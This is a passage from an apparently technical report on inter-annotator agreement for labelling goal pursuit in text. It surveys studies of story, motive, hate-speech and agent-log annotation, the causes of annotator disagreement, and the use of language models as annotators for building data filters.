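In a study of picture stories retold in Mandarin, Zhao and colleagues measured agreement on goals and actions separately. Their scoring scheme has 17 elements, of which two are the time and place of the story. The other 15 cover three episodes, with five elements each: what the character felt or noticed at the start, a goal, an attempt, an outcome and a reaction. Nine of the 17 are therefore goals, attempts or outcomes. The overall kappa between the two human annotators was 0.87, but this includes the time of the story, on which they agreed perfectly. They agreed least on attempts, the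 element closest to the action that a goal-pursuit rubric requires.

The annotators knew the stories in advance and practised together on eight other retellings. The scoring sheet listed acceptable answers for every element, such as the dog wanting to catch the mouse.

The same elements were hard for language models. The best of the four, DeepSeek-R1, reached a kappa of 0.79 with the human annotators for goals, 0.63 for attempts and 0.86 for outcomes. The smallest, a 14-billion-parameter model that runs locally, reached 0.28, 0.31 and 0.72.

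Zhao and colleagues traced many of the errors to two tendencies. First, models often based a label on an action verb without taking account of the words around it. Two of them labelled "he wanted to reach for the balloon" as an attempt. A model that does this might also mistake a post by someone who would love to learn the cello one day for goal pursuit. Second, models based labels on the objects mentioned. When a child walked by with some sausages, two models labelled the dog as having noticed them, though nothing in the sentence suggested it. The prompts contained mostly positive examples, and Zhao and colleagues suggest adding negative ones, which would also be sensible in a rubric for goal pursuit.

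The models did worst on stories told by young adults, with an average kappa of 0.59, whereas the human annotators did best on them, with 0.91. Zhao and colleagues suggest that young adults use more varied words and pack several elements into one sentence. If so, models that do well on simple stories may do worse on real web pages. But the young adults' figures come from only six stories by three people.

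After the test, DeepSeek-R1 labelled all 414 stories in the larger collection and people checked the labels, which took 24 hours instead of an estimated 69. This is a good way to produce labels quickly, but it can't be used to measure agreement, because a person correcting a model's labels has already seen them.

### Motives and wishes

Rashkin, Bosselut and colleagues (2018) report much lower figures in *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories*. They asked crowd workers about the characters in 15,000 very short stories of everyday life. For each line in which a character appeared, four workers decided whether the character was doing something deliberate. "Alex trips" and "Alex is feeling blue" don't count. If at least two workers said yes, other workers described the character's motive in their own words.

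For a third of the stories, three workers also sorted each motive into categories from two psychological theories, Maslow's five broad needs and Reiss's 19 narrower motives, such as food, rest and family. Pairs of workers agreed on 77% of decisions about Maslow's categories and 91% of those about Reiss's, but alpha was only about 0.30 for Maslow's and 0.24 for Reiss's. Workers left most categories blank for any one action, so much of the raw agreement was on categories that neither worker had selected.

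The workers mostly confused motives that resemble each other, such as rest and serenity, so these alphas don't mean that people can't tell when a character wants something. If one worker chooses "rest" for a man lying on a beach and another chooses "serenity", they still agree that he went there for a reason, and a filter needs only that agreement.

The earlier question, whether the character is doing something deliberate, is more relevant because it is close to the working definition of a goal-directed demonstration. Rashkin and colleagues' table of agreement figures leaves it out, but they collected four votes on each case, so agreement could be calculated from their records. After both steps, workers had attributed a motive to the character in about 56,000 of just over 150,000 cases, or a little over a third. The share for web text as a whole is probably much lower, because these are simple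 stories about people doing things.

A project that needed reliable labels for particular motives would have to train its annotators more thoroughly. For *MultivationBench* (2026), a researcher with a background in psychology explained the same two sets of categories to three graduate students, who then received feedback on their typical errors over the first 100 items. A filter for goal pursuit can avoid this extra training by not requiring annotators to identify the motive.

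Annotators of DesireDB, the collection of blog passages described earlier, also didn't have to decide whether anyone had a goal, because square brackets already marked the words that expressed a desire. For *Modelling Protagonist Goals and Desires in First-Person Narrative*, the team searched blogs for 16 verb patterns, and "wanted to" supplied 68% of the 3,680 passages. One author had checked samples of the candidate words beforehand and kept groups in which at least 80% of sentences stated a goal that the surrounding text took up.

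Three crowd workers read each passage and judged whether the desire came true, answering "fulfilled", "unfulfilled" or "unknown". Each passage contained the marked sentence and five sentences on either side. Alpha was 0.63. All three workers agreed on 75% of the passages whose final label was "fulfilled", 67% of those labelled "unfulfilled" and 41% of those labelled "unknown".

The difficulty seems to be that bloggers often don't mention success. In many cases the only sign that a desire came true is that nothing went wrong. If a blogger writes that she hoped to pick up a dictionary and then describes the bus home, some readers will assume that she bought it, and others will answer "unknown". The 41% is also a reason to be careful with the "can't tell" option in a rubric, because annotators may agree on most answers and still disagree about when to choose that one.

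Annotators agree more easily about outcomes when the writer states them. In *M-SENSE* (2023), annotators marked the climax and the resolution in personal stories from two Reddit communities, one of them for confessions. Raw agreement on individual sentences was 81% for resolutions and 74% for climaxes. The Mandarin annotators also agreed more about outcomes than about goals or attempts.

Some researchers doubt that agreement is worth measuring for labels like these. The annotators for *PersonaBank* (2017) spent about two hours on each personal story, building a diagram that links its events to an interpretation of what the characters intend. Each story had one annotator, and the team chose not to measure agreement because a story can be read in many ways. That argument is reasonable for a rich interpretation of a whole story but less convincing for a yes/no label.

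### What AI agents are doing

Annotators may find the logs of AI agents harder to label than stories, since a log often gives no reasons for the agent's actions. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-level taxonomy of 10 actions (such as planning, retrieval and executing), 46 sub-actions and 120 detailed categories.

Two of the taxonomy's authors tested it on sentences from research papers about agents. After a warm-up batch and a discussion, they labelled 15 sentences independently and reached a kappa of 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for sub-actions. They then spent an hour and a half identifying ambiguous definitions, which led to explicit rules for the boundaries between categories. On 20 new sentences, kappa was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions.

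The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. On 20 sentences, a kappa of 0.87 most likely means two disagreements, and 0.72 means about five. The sentences were also fairly easy. When a paper describes a planner that "formulates a comprehensive analysis workflow", its authors have already interpreted the agent's behaviour, and the annotator only has to match "formulates" and "workflow" to a category.

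A later test used 90 quotes from the logs themselves. Human agreement was still good for actions (kappa 0.81), but fell to 0.44 for sub-actions and 0.27 for the detailed categories. The 95% confidence interval for sub-actions is 0.32 to 0.56, so the 0.72 from the research papers looks too high for real logs. A developer who tested a goal-pursuit rubric on tidy summaries could overestimate agreement in the same way.

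Gao and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro label logs. On ten logs, Fleiss' kappa among the three models was 0.76, 0.71 and 0.65 for the three levels. For the detailed categories, that is far above the 0.27 between people. But agreement between each model and the human labels on 36 quotes was much lower for those categories, with a kappa of only 0.27 to 0.33.

The models seem to apply the detailed categories in much the same way as each other, but differently from people. Part of the gap may come from the method, since the figures for agreement between models cover only the pieces of text that all three picked out. Even so, consistent answers from several models are poor evidence that a person applying the same rubric would agree with them.

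All these agents were working on assigned tasks, so the annotators never had to decide whether there was a goal. They were sorting goal-directed behaviour into kinds, and their high agreement on the ten broad kinds doesn't show that they would agree on which behaviour is goal-directed.

### Stories and how-to pages

Annotators who label a whole text must decide how much of a feature it needs to qualify for the label. *ARGUS* used a codebook from StorySeeker (2024), a toolkit for finding stories in online posts, and had seven annotators decide whether each comment in a collection of argumentative texts was a story. Fleiss' kappa was 0.40. When the team divided the annotators into two groups according to who agreed with whom, kappa was 0.50 in one group and 0.61 in the other.

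Some of that rise was inevitable, because grouping people who agree raises agreement within the group even if the differences between annotators are partly luck. In a more convincing check, the team split the comments into two random halves, ranked the annotators in each half by how often they answered "story", and found the same order in both. If all seven had been equally strict, the two orders would match about once in 5,040 tries. The annotators therefore had different thresholds, and more practice with the same codebook might not have removed the differences.

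If annotators were asked whether a whole web page "shows goal pursuit", they would probably disagree in the same way, with some flagging a page for one sentence and others requiring a full episode. This is another reason to label passages rather than whole pages.

For a page such as a recipe, a rubric can have annotators decide whether the text is a set of instructions before they decide whether it shows goal pursuit. Research on web registers deals with the first decision. A register is a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as a news report or an interview. In *Developing a Bottom-up, User-Based Method of Web Register Classification*, Egbert, Biber and Davies had ordinary web users classify pages through a survey built as a decision tree. The survey has a separate category for how-to and instructional pages, which includes technical support.

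The researchers developed the survey over ten pilot studies, measuring agreement after each one and revising the survey accordingly. It began as a rubric with written descriptions, became a flowchart with examples, and ended as an online questionnaire in which each answer determined the next question. A goal-pursuit project could use the same branching structure for the question about form, so that annotators identify instructions before they think about goals.

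### Which figures can be compared

The table collects the human agreement figures. Some studies appear more than once because the label or the material changed.

| Study | Unit | Label | Annotators | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Sentence from a research paper | 10 kinds of agent action | 2 authors | Cohen's kappa | 0.87 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Retold picture story | Goal present or absent | 2 trained annotators | Cohen's kappa | 0.85 |
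| Gao and colleagues | Quote from an agent's log | 10 kinds of agent action | 2 people | Cohen's kappa | 0.81 |
| Johnson and colleagues | Three-sentence passage | Thoughts and goals, from 1 to 5 | 1 author against 2 others | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.78 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Retold picture story | Attempt present or absent | 2 trained annotators | Cohen's kappa | 0.73 |
| *Modelling Protagonist Goals and Desires in First-Person Narrative* | Blog passage of 11 sentences | Whether a desire came true | 3 crowd workers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.63 |
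| Gao and colleagues | Quote from an agent's log | 46 kinds of sub-action | 2 people | Cohen's kappa | 0.44 |
| *ARGUS* | Whole comment | Story or not | 7 annotators | Fleiss' kappa | 0.40 |
| Rashkin and colleagues | One character in one line | 5 broad needs | 3 crowd workers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.30 |
| Rashkin and colleagues | One character in one line | 19 narrower motives | 3 crowd workers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 |

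Comparisons within a study are the safest. When the same people labelled the same agent logs at three levels of detail, they agreed less when there were more categories. The two annotators of the Mandarin stories found attempts harder to label than goals. Workers labelling the blog passages agreed much less about "unknown" than about the other answers. All three results favour a rubric with few categories and examples of cases where annotators should answer "can't tell".

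Across studies, the highest agreement figures come from small teams who had trained or worked together, and the lowest from crowd workers. Training probably helps, but the table can't show how much, because the trained teams also had easier material, such as a story they already knew or a sentence that named the action. Nobody gave crowd workers the Mandarin scoring sheet or asked a trained pair to sort motives into 19 categories.

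The choice of statistic makes some rows look further apart than they are. In the blog passages, all three workers agreed 66% of the time and only two agreed another 32%, so the average pair agreed on about 77%, the same as the raw agreement on Maslow's five needs. Yet alpha is 0.63 for the blogs and 0.30 for the needs, mainly because the workers left most of the needs unticked. Johnson and colleagues' 0.78 isn't equivalent to a kappa of 0.78 on a yes/no label, because alpha for an ordered scale usually counts near misses as partial agreement.

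Levi and colleagues' kappa of 0.70 for plot elements in news sentences may be the best available proxy for how far annotators would agree on whether anyone in a text has a goal. A pilot on random web passages would be a better guide than any of these figures.

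## Finding out why annotators disagree: lessons from toxicity and hate speech

An agreement figure measures how much annotators disagree but doesn't explain why, and rubric designers need to know why before they can decide what to change. Nobody seems to have studied why annotators disagree about goal pursuit. The best evidence comes from labels for hate speech and toxicity (a broader term for hateful, derogatory or offensive language), where agreement is often low.

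Most disagreements have one or more of four causes:

| Cause | Example for goal pursuit | Sign | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the rubric | No rule covers chess commentaries | Annotators split on many documents of one kind | A new rule |
| Missing or ambiguous text | "She moved the ladder", with nothing before or after it | Answers change when annotators see more of the page, or nobody can settle on one | More text, or "can't tell" |
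| Lasting difference between annotators | One annotator thinks that programs can't have aims | Each annotator gives the same answer weeks later | An explicit policy, and training in it |
| Slip | An annotator skims a page or clicks the wrong button | The annotator corrects it on rereading | A second label |

These causes overlap. For example, a vague rule leaves more room for personal opinion. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of the reasons for disagreement about toxicity, acknowledges that its own categories overlap too.

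### Gaps in the rubric

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested whether a definition is enough to make people agree. They collected German tweets about the refugee crisis and had 56 people judge 20 of them. Of these people, 25 saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone answered whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the questions and groups, and the definition didn't consistently raise it.

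People who saw the definition wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% for those who didn't, but the definition had little effect on which tweets they found hateful. For each tweet, Ross and colleagues calculated the share of each group that called it hate speech, and the two groups' shares had a correlation of 0.895. With groups of this size and alphas this low, that is about what we would expect if the definition had made no difference.

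The researchers' own agreement wasn't much higher. Six of them had labelled the full collection of tweets in pairs, with an alpha of 0.38, although they knew the published definitions. In their discussions, they found considerable ambiguity in those definitions. One example is the tweet "the refugees will live off our money", which is a generalisation and arguably unfair, but may or may not be hate speech. A rule about generalisations would settle how to label that tweet and many others.

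Röttger and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion, since detailed guidelines helped their annotators agree but a short definition didn't. Much of the disagreement in Ross and colleagues' survey therefore probably came from gaps that more detailed rules could have filled, though the two studies used different tweets in different languages.

People can use the same familiar word to mean different things. *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection* (Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues, 2022) points out that some researchers define "abusive" by the speaker's intent to injure and others by the effect on the reader. Of the 135 hate speech datasets surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), 23 had no published definition at all. "Goal" could cause similar confusion. "The tax cut widened the deficit" describes a result of a government's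 action, but the government probably wasn't aiming for a bigger deficit. Annotators need a rule to judge by the aim rather than the result.

### Missing or ambiguous text

*Quantifying the impact of context* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) tested what happens when annotators see a comment on its own. Ten master's students, who had each labelled about 50,000 comments for earlier projects, sorted 10,759 YouTube comments and replies into acceptable, inappropriate, offensive and violent. In the first round, they read whole discussion threads under videos about COVID-19. Two weeks later, they labelled isolated comments in random order. Two students labelled each comment in each round, and no student labelled the same comment twice.

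Context raised alpha by only 0.035 on average, but eight of the ten students agreed more with the others when they had it. The evidence that context helped was stronger for replies than for comments that started a thread.

Context affected the rarest category, violent comments, more than the small average suggests. When Ljubešić and colleagues compared labels given with and without context, they found 62 pairs in which a comment was labelled violent with context and acceptable without it, 23 pairs with the opposite change, and only 52 pairs in which it was labelled violent both times. One comment, "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb", was posted under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress. Both students who saw the thread called it violent, and both who saw only the comment called it acceptable.

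The annotators all agreed on that comment in each round, even though they chose opposite labels in the two rounds. High agreement therefore doesn't show that annotators had enough text. To find out, the designers have to show them more of the page and see whether their answers change.

Without context, the students tended to assume that a comment was harmless, and the share of "acceptable" labels rose by 2.5 percentage points. Annotators using the sample rubric would probably lean the same way, because they must choose the reading that assumes less. Short passages could therefore make goal pursuit look rarer than it is.

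The most extreme changes depended more on the topic of the video and the thread as a whole than on neighbouring replies. This supports Johnson and colleagues' practice of giving annotators a short description of the source document, which is much quicker to read than the full document.

Some texts remain ambiguous even when annotators read them in full. For example, a novelist may never reveal whether a character missed her train on purpose. The rubric can specify how to label such cases, but it can't resolve the ambiguity.

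### Lasting differences between annotators

*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes Krippendorff's distinction between random variation, which is unavoidable when people label text, and systematic disagreement, which depends on features of the text or the annotators. Adding annotators of the same kind averages out random variation, but it can't remove a bias they share.

To study systematic disagreement, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their own beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the prejudiced posts as less racist (correlation −0.57). Statistically, these beliefs account for about a third of the variation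 in people's average ratings of those posts. A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, found an association in the same direction.

People who scored high on this scale were more lenient about some posts and stricter about others. For example, they tended to rate African American English as more toxic than other people did. Changing the cut-off between toxic and harmless therefore wouldn't bring their labels into line with other people's.

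Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for opinions, which gave annotators' beliefs as much influence as possible. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) gave 109 crowd workers instructions and examples for labelling sexist hate speech in tweets. Agreement was still low, with an alpha of about 0.15 for yes/no labels. Left-leaning workers matched the experts' yes/no labels for 70% of tweets, right-leaning workers for 63% and centrists for 58%.

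Those percentages depend partly on how many tweets each worker flagged. The experts had labelled 90 of the 140 tweets as not hateful, so a worker who never flagged anything would match them about 64% of the time. A worker who flagged a lot of tweets would usually match them less often, whatever the reason for flagging. Workers who scored high on benevolent sexism (patronising attitudes to women that sound positive) matched the experts less often, but they also flagged more tweets. Part of the apparent effect of attitudes may therefore be a difference in how readily people flag tweets.

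Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other workers. Most put the task instructions ahead of their own views, partly because clients can refuse to pay for work that doesn't follow the instructions. One would use his own idea of hate speech only if the task gave no definition. Another sometimes put her values above the instructions. A third had learned from earlier tasks to expect hate speech to include something like a call to violence. Annotators who have worked on other projects may likewise have fixed ideas about what an "agent" is, so their training should include examples that contradict the most likely of these ideas.

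### Slips and unstable answers

An annotator who misreads a page will often give a different answer the next time, but few projects check for this. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 speakers of German and English label 96 texts as hateful or not, then label them again two to eight weeks later. Half the texts changed language between rounds. The annotators gave the same answer 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. Changing the language didn't make them less consistent.

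This result helps to explain why the annotators disagreed. Two people disagreed on about 36% of the texts, and one person's answers differed between the two rounds on about 25%. If everyone had held the same views but wavered this much, two people would still have disagreed on about 25% of the texts. Lasting differences of opinion would then explain only the other ten or so percentage points. This is a rough estimate, since some people may have changed their minds for good between the rounds.

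Annotators matched their own earlier answers between 20% and 92% of the time. Random answers would match about half the time, so the annotator at 20% had probably adopted a very different standard or mixed up the two answer options.

Annotators who change their answers aren't always being careless. Some texts are hard to judge, and these annotators had only a short definition and two examples. Abercrombie and colleagues mention a study of abusive language in which experts worked under closer supervision and agreed with their own earlier labels at a kappa of 0.89.

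Relabelling also helps to sort texts by the cause of disagreement. If annotators repeat their own answers but disagree with each other, the cause is probably a lasting difference in opinion or in how they read the rules. If they also change their own answers, the text is probably ambiguous or difficult. Combining labels helps with unstable answers, and the majority vote in this study stayed the same for 88% of the texts.

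### How common each cause is

In *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (2023), Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues examined 2,574 tweets on which five crowd workers had split three to two or four to one over whether each was offensive. A trained linguist read each tweet and recorded the most likely reason for the disagreement.

| Main reason | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 1,699 | 66% |
| Ambiguous wording | 503 | 20% |
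| Missing information | 360 | 14% |
| Careless labelling | 12 | 0.5% |

The categories don't include gaps in the rubric, so this is only weak evidence that a better rubric would do little to reduce disagreement on most of these tweets. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), which compares several lists of reasons for disagreement, notes that an earlier list did include an imprecise annotation scheme. Sandri and colleagues put one tweet, which predicts that the second wave of COVID-19 is "about to be a bitch", under subjectivity because people differ on whether such words offend. A rule that swearing doesn't count as offensive unless it is aimed at someone would settle how to label it.

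The linguist also had to guess the reasons from the tweets. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that this approach infers an annotator's bias from the text, for example from a divisive topic. A second linguist sorted 200 of the tweets, and the two linguists agreed with a kappa of 0.59. About 40% of the tweets had more than one reason for disagreement. The figure for carelessness is very low, probably because quality control was strict when the labels were collected.

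In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had annotators explain their own disagreements. Three annotators first answered detailed questions about what each Reddit comment implied. They then reviewed their answers alongside each other's, corrected their mistakes and classified the remaining disagreements. All three had originally agreed on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Once errors were corrected and cases with several right answers were counted as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. The annotators attributed most of the remaining disagreements to different but defensible readings.

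One comment discussed whether God was punishing Turkey with an earthquake. One annotator took its main implication to be that Muslim Turks had come to harm, while the other two thought it was about bad behaviour by President Erdoğan or his government. They accepted that both readings were correct. Schouten and colleagues also distinguish disagreements that follow from an earlier one. For example, if two annotators see different aims in a passage, they may also disagree about whether anything got in the agent's way. The designers should count the two disagreements as one problem.

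The percentages may not apply to other labels. They come from only 47 of the 499 English comments, and the annotators already agreed that these comments were toxic or had given the same answers to the other opening questions. The analysis therefore doesn't explain disagreements about whether a comment is toxic, for which kappa was 0.35 in English. Seeing the other answers may also have made annotators more willing to accept them.

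### Revising the rubric

These studies suggest a procedure for a goal-pursuit project:

1. At least three annotators label a few hundred passages independently and write down the aim they see in each passage they flag.
2. At least two weeks later, each relabels about 100 of those passages, including some on which everyone agreed.
3. Annotators reread the disputed passages without seeing each other's answers, to find slips. They then read more of each page, to find missing text.
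4. Two people independently sort the disagreements that remain, asking whether a rule could settle each passage and others like it.
5. The designers add the rules and examples, and change how much text annotators see if necessary.
6. Annotators who took no part in the discussions apply the new version to fresh passages.

The passages for rereading should include some undisputed ones, so that annotators don't take the request as a hint to change their answer. The two people sorting disagreements by cause should also report their own agreement, since Sandri and colleagues' linguists often disagreed.

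New rules need to be tested on fresh passages, because agreement on the old ones will almost always improve after annotators discuss them. Suppose annotators disagree on 30 of 200 passages, discuss those 30 and write new rules. They may then agree on all 200, but if the rules settle only a third of such cases, disagreement on fresh passages will fall only from 15% to 10%.

Agreement on the disputed passages would rise even without any discussion. The designers picked these passages because annotators disagreed on them, so agreement starts at zero and cannot fall. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half of the passages the next time. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their revised categories for agent behaviour on new sentences.

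A fresh sample can still be misleading if it is small or happens to be easier. With 200 passages in each round, a fall from 15% to 10% could easily be chance, and a project would need nearly 700 per round to have a good chance of detecting it. To test a rule with fewer passages, the project could collect 50 new ones of the kind the rule covers, such as chess commentaries, and randomly assign annotators to the old or new rubric. It could then check a smaller random sample to see whether the rule has caused problems elsewhere.

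### What adjudication can hide

An adjudicator's label doesn't show whether the annotators disagreed. A chess commentary that split them two to one gets the same "no" as a wish to learn the cello that every annotator labelled "no". If the annotators settle a case by discussion, the record may even show a unanimous decision when one of them simply argued more confidently.

This can also distort later comparisons. In Hettiachchi and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled the tweets, and an expert settled their conflicts. The crowd workers' "accuracy" was their agreement with the final labels, so a worker who agreed with the overruled researcher counted as wrong. Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that expert labels for hate speech aren't the same as the truth.

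Near-perfect agreement can hide ambiguity. Abercrombie and colleagues used a dataset whose creators had reported almost perfect agreement between two annotators. But when 22 new people labelled the texts, their majority vote matched the original labels only 72% of the time. Some of the texts were translations, but the match was only 74% for the English ones. The original pair may have shared an understanding that the published definition didn't convey.

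When an adjudicator does settle a case, the file should record the cause of the disagreement as well as the original answers.

### What is likely to apply to goal pursuit

Revision rounds, relabelling and tests with extra context should work for almost any label. The share of disagreement due to each cause is much less likely to carry over to other labels, because it depends on what annotators are judging.

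Judgements of offence depend on who might be hurt and who is judging. *D3CODE* (2024), a study of offensiveness across cultures, found that labels varied most for texts that mentioned particular social groups. The standard deviation was 0.47 for these texts and 0.41 for a comparison set drawn from texts already known to be contentious. A recipe or a bug report has no obvious victim, so annotators' attitudes may matter less when they label goal pursuit. Disagreements might instead come mostly from how much annotators infer and how much evidence they require.

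Some evidence from similar tasks supports this hypothesis. In *ARGUS*, ranking the annotators by strictness gave the same order on two random sets of comments. Sandri and colleagues note that when people judge whether one sentence follows from another, they often disagree because a word's meaning is underspecified or the conclusion is only probable. In *SeedBERT* (2022), annotators mostly agreed on which emotions were present in a video clip, but agreed less about which was strongest. Annotators may similarly agree that a passage contains some goal pursuit but disagree about whether it contains enough to flag.

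But annotators' attitudes could still affect how they label text about some kinds of agent. Someone convinced that software can't want anything may label every program's log as not goal-directed, and someone who distrusts large companies may interpret every price rise as part of a strategy.

A pilot could test the hypothesis by checking which annotator flagged each passage they disagree on. Suppose a lenient annotator flags 60 of 200 passages and a strict one flags 40. If they differ only in how much evidence they require, the lenient annotator will have flagged all 40 of the strict one's passages, plus 20 more. If they have only 25 flagged passages in common, the lenient annotator flagged 35 that the strict one didn't, and the strict one flagged 15 that the lenient one didn't. A few of those 15 could be slips, and relabelling would show how many to expect. If 15 is well above that number,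 the annotators probably disagree about what counts.

To test how inference affects disagreement, the designers can show more of the page to a randomly chosen group of annotators. If the annotators in that group disagree with each other much less than the rest do, the rest were probably inferring the missing context in different ways.

Testing whether people's attitudes affect their labels takes more people but fewer passages, as in Sap and colleagues' larger study. The designers could have people label about 20 passages on companies, animals, programs and individuals, and then answer questions about whether such things can have goals. About 30 people would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.5, but a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85. The hypothesis would be less plausible if people's views predicted their labels, or if the people strictest about programs were the most lenient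 about companies.

### Whether to preserve disagreement

Some researchers think projects shouldn't resolve disagreements into a single label. Frenda and colleagues, in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, describe how this usual practice suppresses minority perspectives. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) warns that it can produce biased results on subjective tasks. Fortuna and colleagues give the example of three annotators who all agree that cats are better than dogs. Their perfect agreement reflects their preferences rather than the animals' relative merits.

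This argument is strongest for hate speech because the minority may include the people a post attacks. If two annotators who have never heard a coded insult outvote one who has, the project loses the most relevant answer. Keeping disagreements can also help with training. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that tweets with low agreement still helped train systems to detect offensive language, and that their labels weren't random.

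A filter still has to apply one policy, which was also the argument for prescriptive annotation. We also have less reason here to treat each annotator's view of a recipe as authoritative, because the label is meant to change what a model learns. If removing recipes doesn't change the model's behaviour, the developer has a good reason to keep them, no matter how many annotators see a goal in them.

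But the filter's policy only has to determine what happens to a document, so the project can keep every annotator's answer. One developer might delete passages that two of three annotators flagged, and a more cautious one might delete anything that a single annotator flagged. Both policies are consistent, and both work with the same set of labels. The annotators would still need to follow the same rubric, because a two-to-one vote means little if they were answering different questions.

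## Using language models as annotators

People can label a few thousand documents, but a classifier used for filtering may need far more examples. Many projects therefore have people label a small sample and a language model label the rest. Nobody seems to have tested this on goal pursuit, so the evidence comes from labelling topics, page types, app reviews and the logs of AI agents.

### The usual procedure

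1. People apply the rubric to a sample of documents.
2. The designers put the rubric into a prompt and have several models label the same documents.
3. They choose the model and prompt whose labels best match the people's, allowing for cost.
4. The chosen model labels a much larger sample.
5. The designers train a small classifier on the model's labels and run it on the whole collection.

Fereidouni, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews*, followed the first four steps to find reviews that mention privacy or security. Two of the researchers labelled 300 reviews with a kappa of 0.87, and a third settled their disagreements. The team then tried ten models with eight prompts each. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest F1 score, 0.97, so they used it to label 18.63 million reviews, and it flagged 601,257 of them.

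That 0.97 is probably a little too high, because the team used the same 300 reviews to choose the best of the 80 combinations of model and prompt and to score it. If every combination were right 95% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the highest score on 300 documents would still be about 98% by chance. The effect is smaller with real models, because they make many of the same mistakes. A project can avoid it by scoring the final model and prompt on a second set of documents that it hasn't used before.

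Low prevalence is a bigger problem. The model flagged only about 3% of the reviews. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones, about 180,000 of its 601,257 flags (30%) would be mistakes. In a sample of 300 reviews, that error rate would produce about three mistakes at most, which is too few to measure the rate.

Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) carried out the later steps on a pretraining collection of 23.6 billion web documents in *Essential-Web v1.0*. Their 12 labels cover features such as subject, type of page and depth of reasoning. To choose a teacher, the model whose labels the small classifier learns to copy, they first compared three open models with two reference models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-V3 matched the references best, with an average kappa of 0.80, but they chose Qwen2.5-32B, which reached 0.74 and ran much faster.

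The teacher labelled 104.6 million documents, and the team trained a model of 0.5 billion parameters on a sample of them. This student was 50 times faster than the teacher but still needed about 90,000 GPU-hours to label the full collection. On random documents, its average kappa with the references was 0.71, slightly below the teacher's. Some individual labels changed much more than the average. For errors left over from text extraction, kappa fell from 0.74 to 0.27. A goal-pursuit project should therefore check the student on each question in the rubric.

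Hojel and colleagues used no human labels to choose the teacher or to calculate the student's kappa. They justified this with a separate test that compared models with people.

### People who agree more with models than with each other

For this test, six people labelled 1,150 web documents by subject, type of page, depth of reasoning and level of education. Three of them labelled one half and three the other half. The table gives each person's average kappa across the four labels.

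| Person | With the two other people | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | With DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 and 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.41 and 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.50 and 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.38 and 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| E | 0.38 and 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| F | 0.42 and 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Every person agreed more with both models than with either of the other people in their group. The two models had the highest agreement with each other, with a kappa of 0.81. Johnson and colleagues found something similar in their study of narrative, where models came about as close to one author's ratings as that author's colleagues did.

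Part of the pattern may come from the scoring. Annotators could give up to two labels per question, and Hojel and colleagues counted two answers as agreeing if they shared any label. If one person labels a page "tutorial" and another labels it "FAQ", they disagree, but a model that gives both labels agrees with each of them. The chance correction accounts for how often each annotator gives a second label, but a well-chosen second label still raises agreement. This couldn't happen with a yes/no label for goal pursuit.

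The pattern can also appear with yes/no labels, because two people can disagree when either of them makes a mistake, but a person can disagree with an annotator who is always right only when the person makes a mistake.

A model that agrees with each of two human annotators more than they agree with each other could be better than both of them. The two annotators in the earlier worked example each catch 80% of true cases and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. At 5% prevalence, they disagree on about 106 of 1,000 documents, and their kappa is 0.33. A perfect annotator would flag exactly the 50 true cases. Each human annotator misses 10 of these and wrongly flags about 48 other documents, so each disagrees with the perfect annotator on about 58. Raw agreement with the perfect annotator is then 0.9425 and chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.0875 + 0.95 × 0.9125 = 0.871, so kappa is (0.9425 − 0.871) ÷ 0.129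 = 0.55.

A language model could label pages less accurately than people do. Suppose that 1,000 pages include 50 goal-directed demonstrations and 100 recipes, which annotators should not flag under the rubric. Suppose also that people flag many of the recipes anyway, and the model flags all 100.

| | Demonstrations (50) | Recipes (100) | Other pages (850) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by one person | 40 | 40 | 17 | 41% |
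| Flagged by at least two of three people | 45 | 35 | 1 | 55% |
| Flagged by the model | 50 | 100 | 0 | 33% |

If people err independently within each kind of page, kappa is 0.44 between two people and 0.60 between the model and each person. The model agrees with people on the demonstrations they correctly flag, but also on the recipes they wrongly flag, and two-thirds of its flags are wrong. People are weakly biased towards flagging recipes, which a majority vote partly corrects, but the model applies the bias to every recipe.

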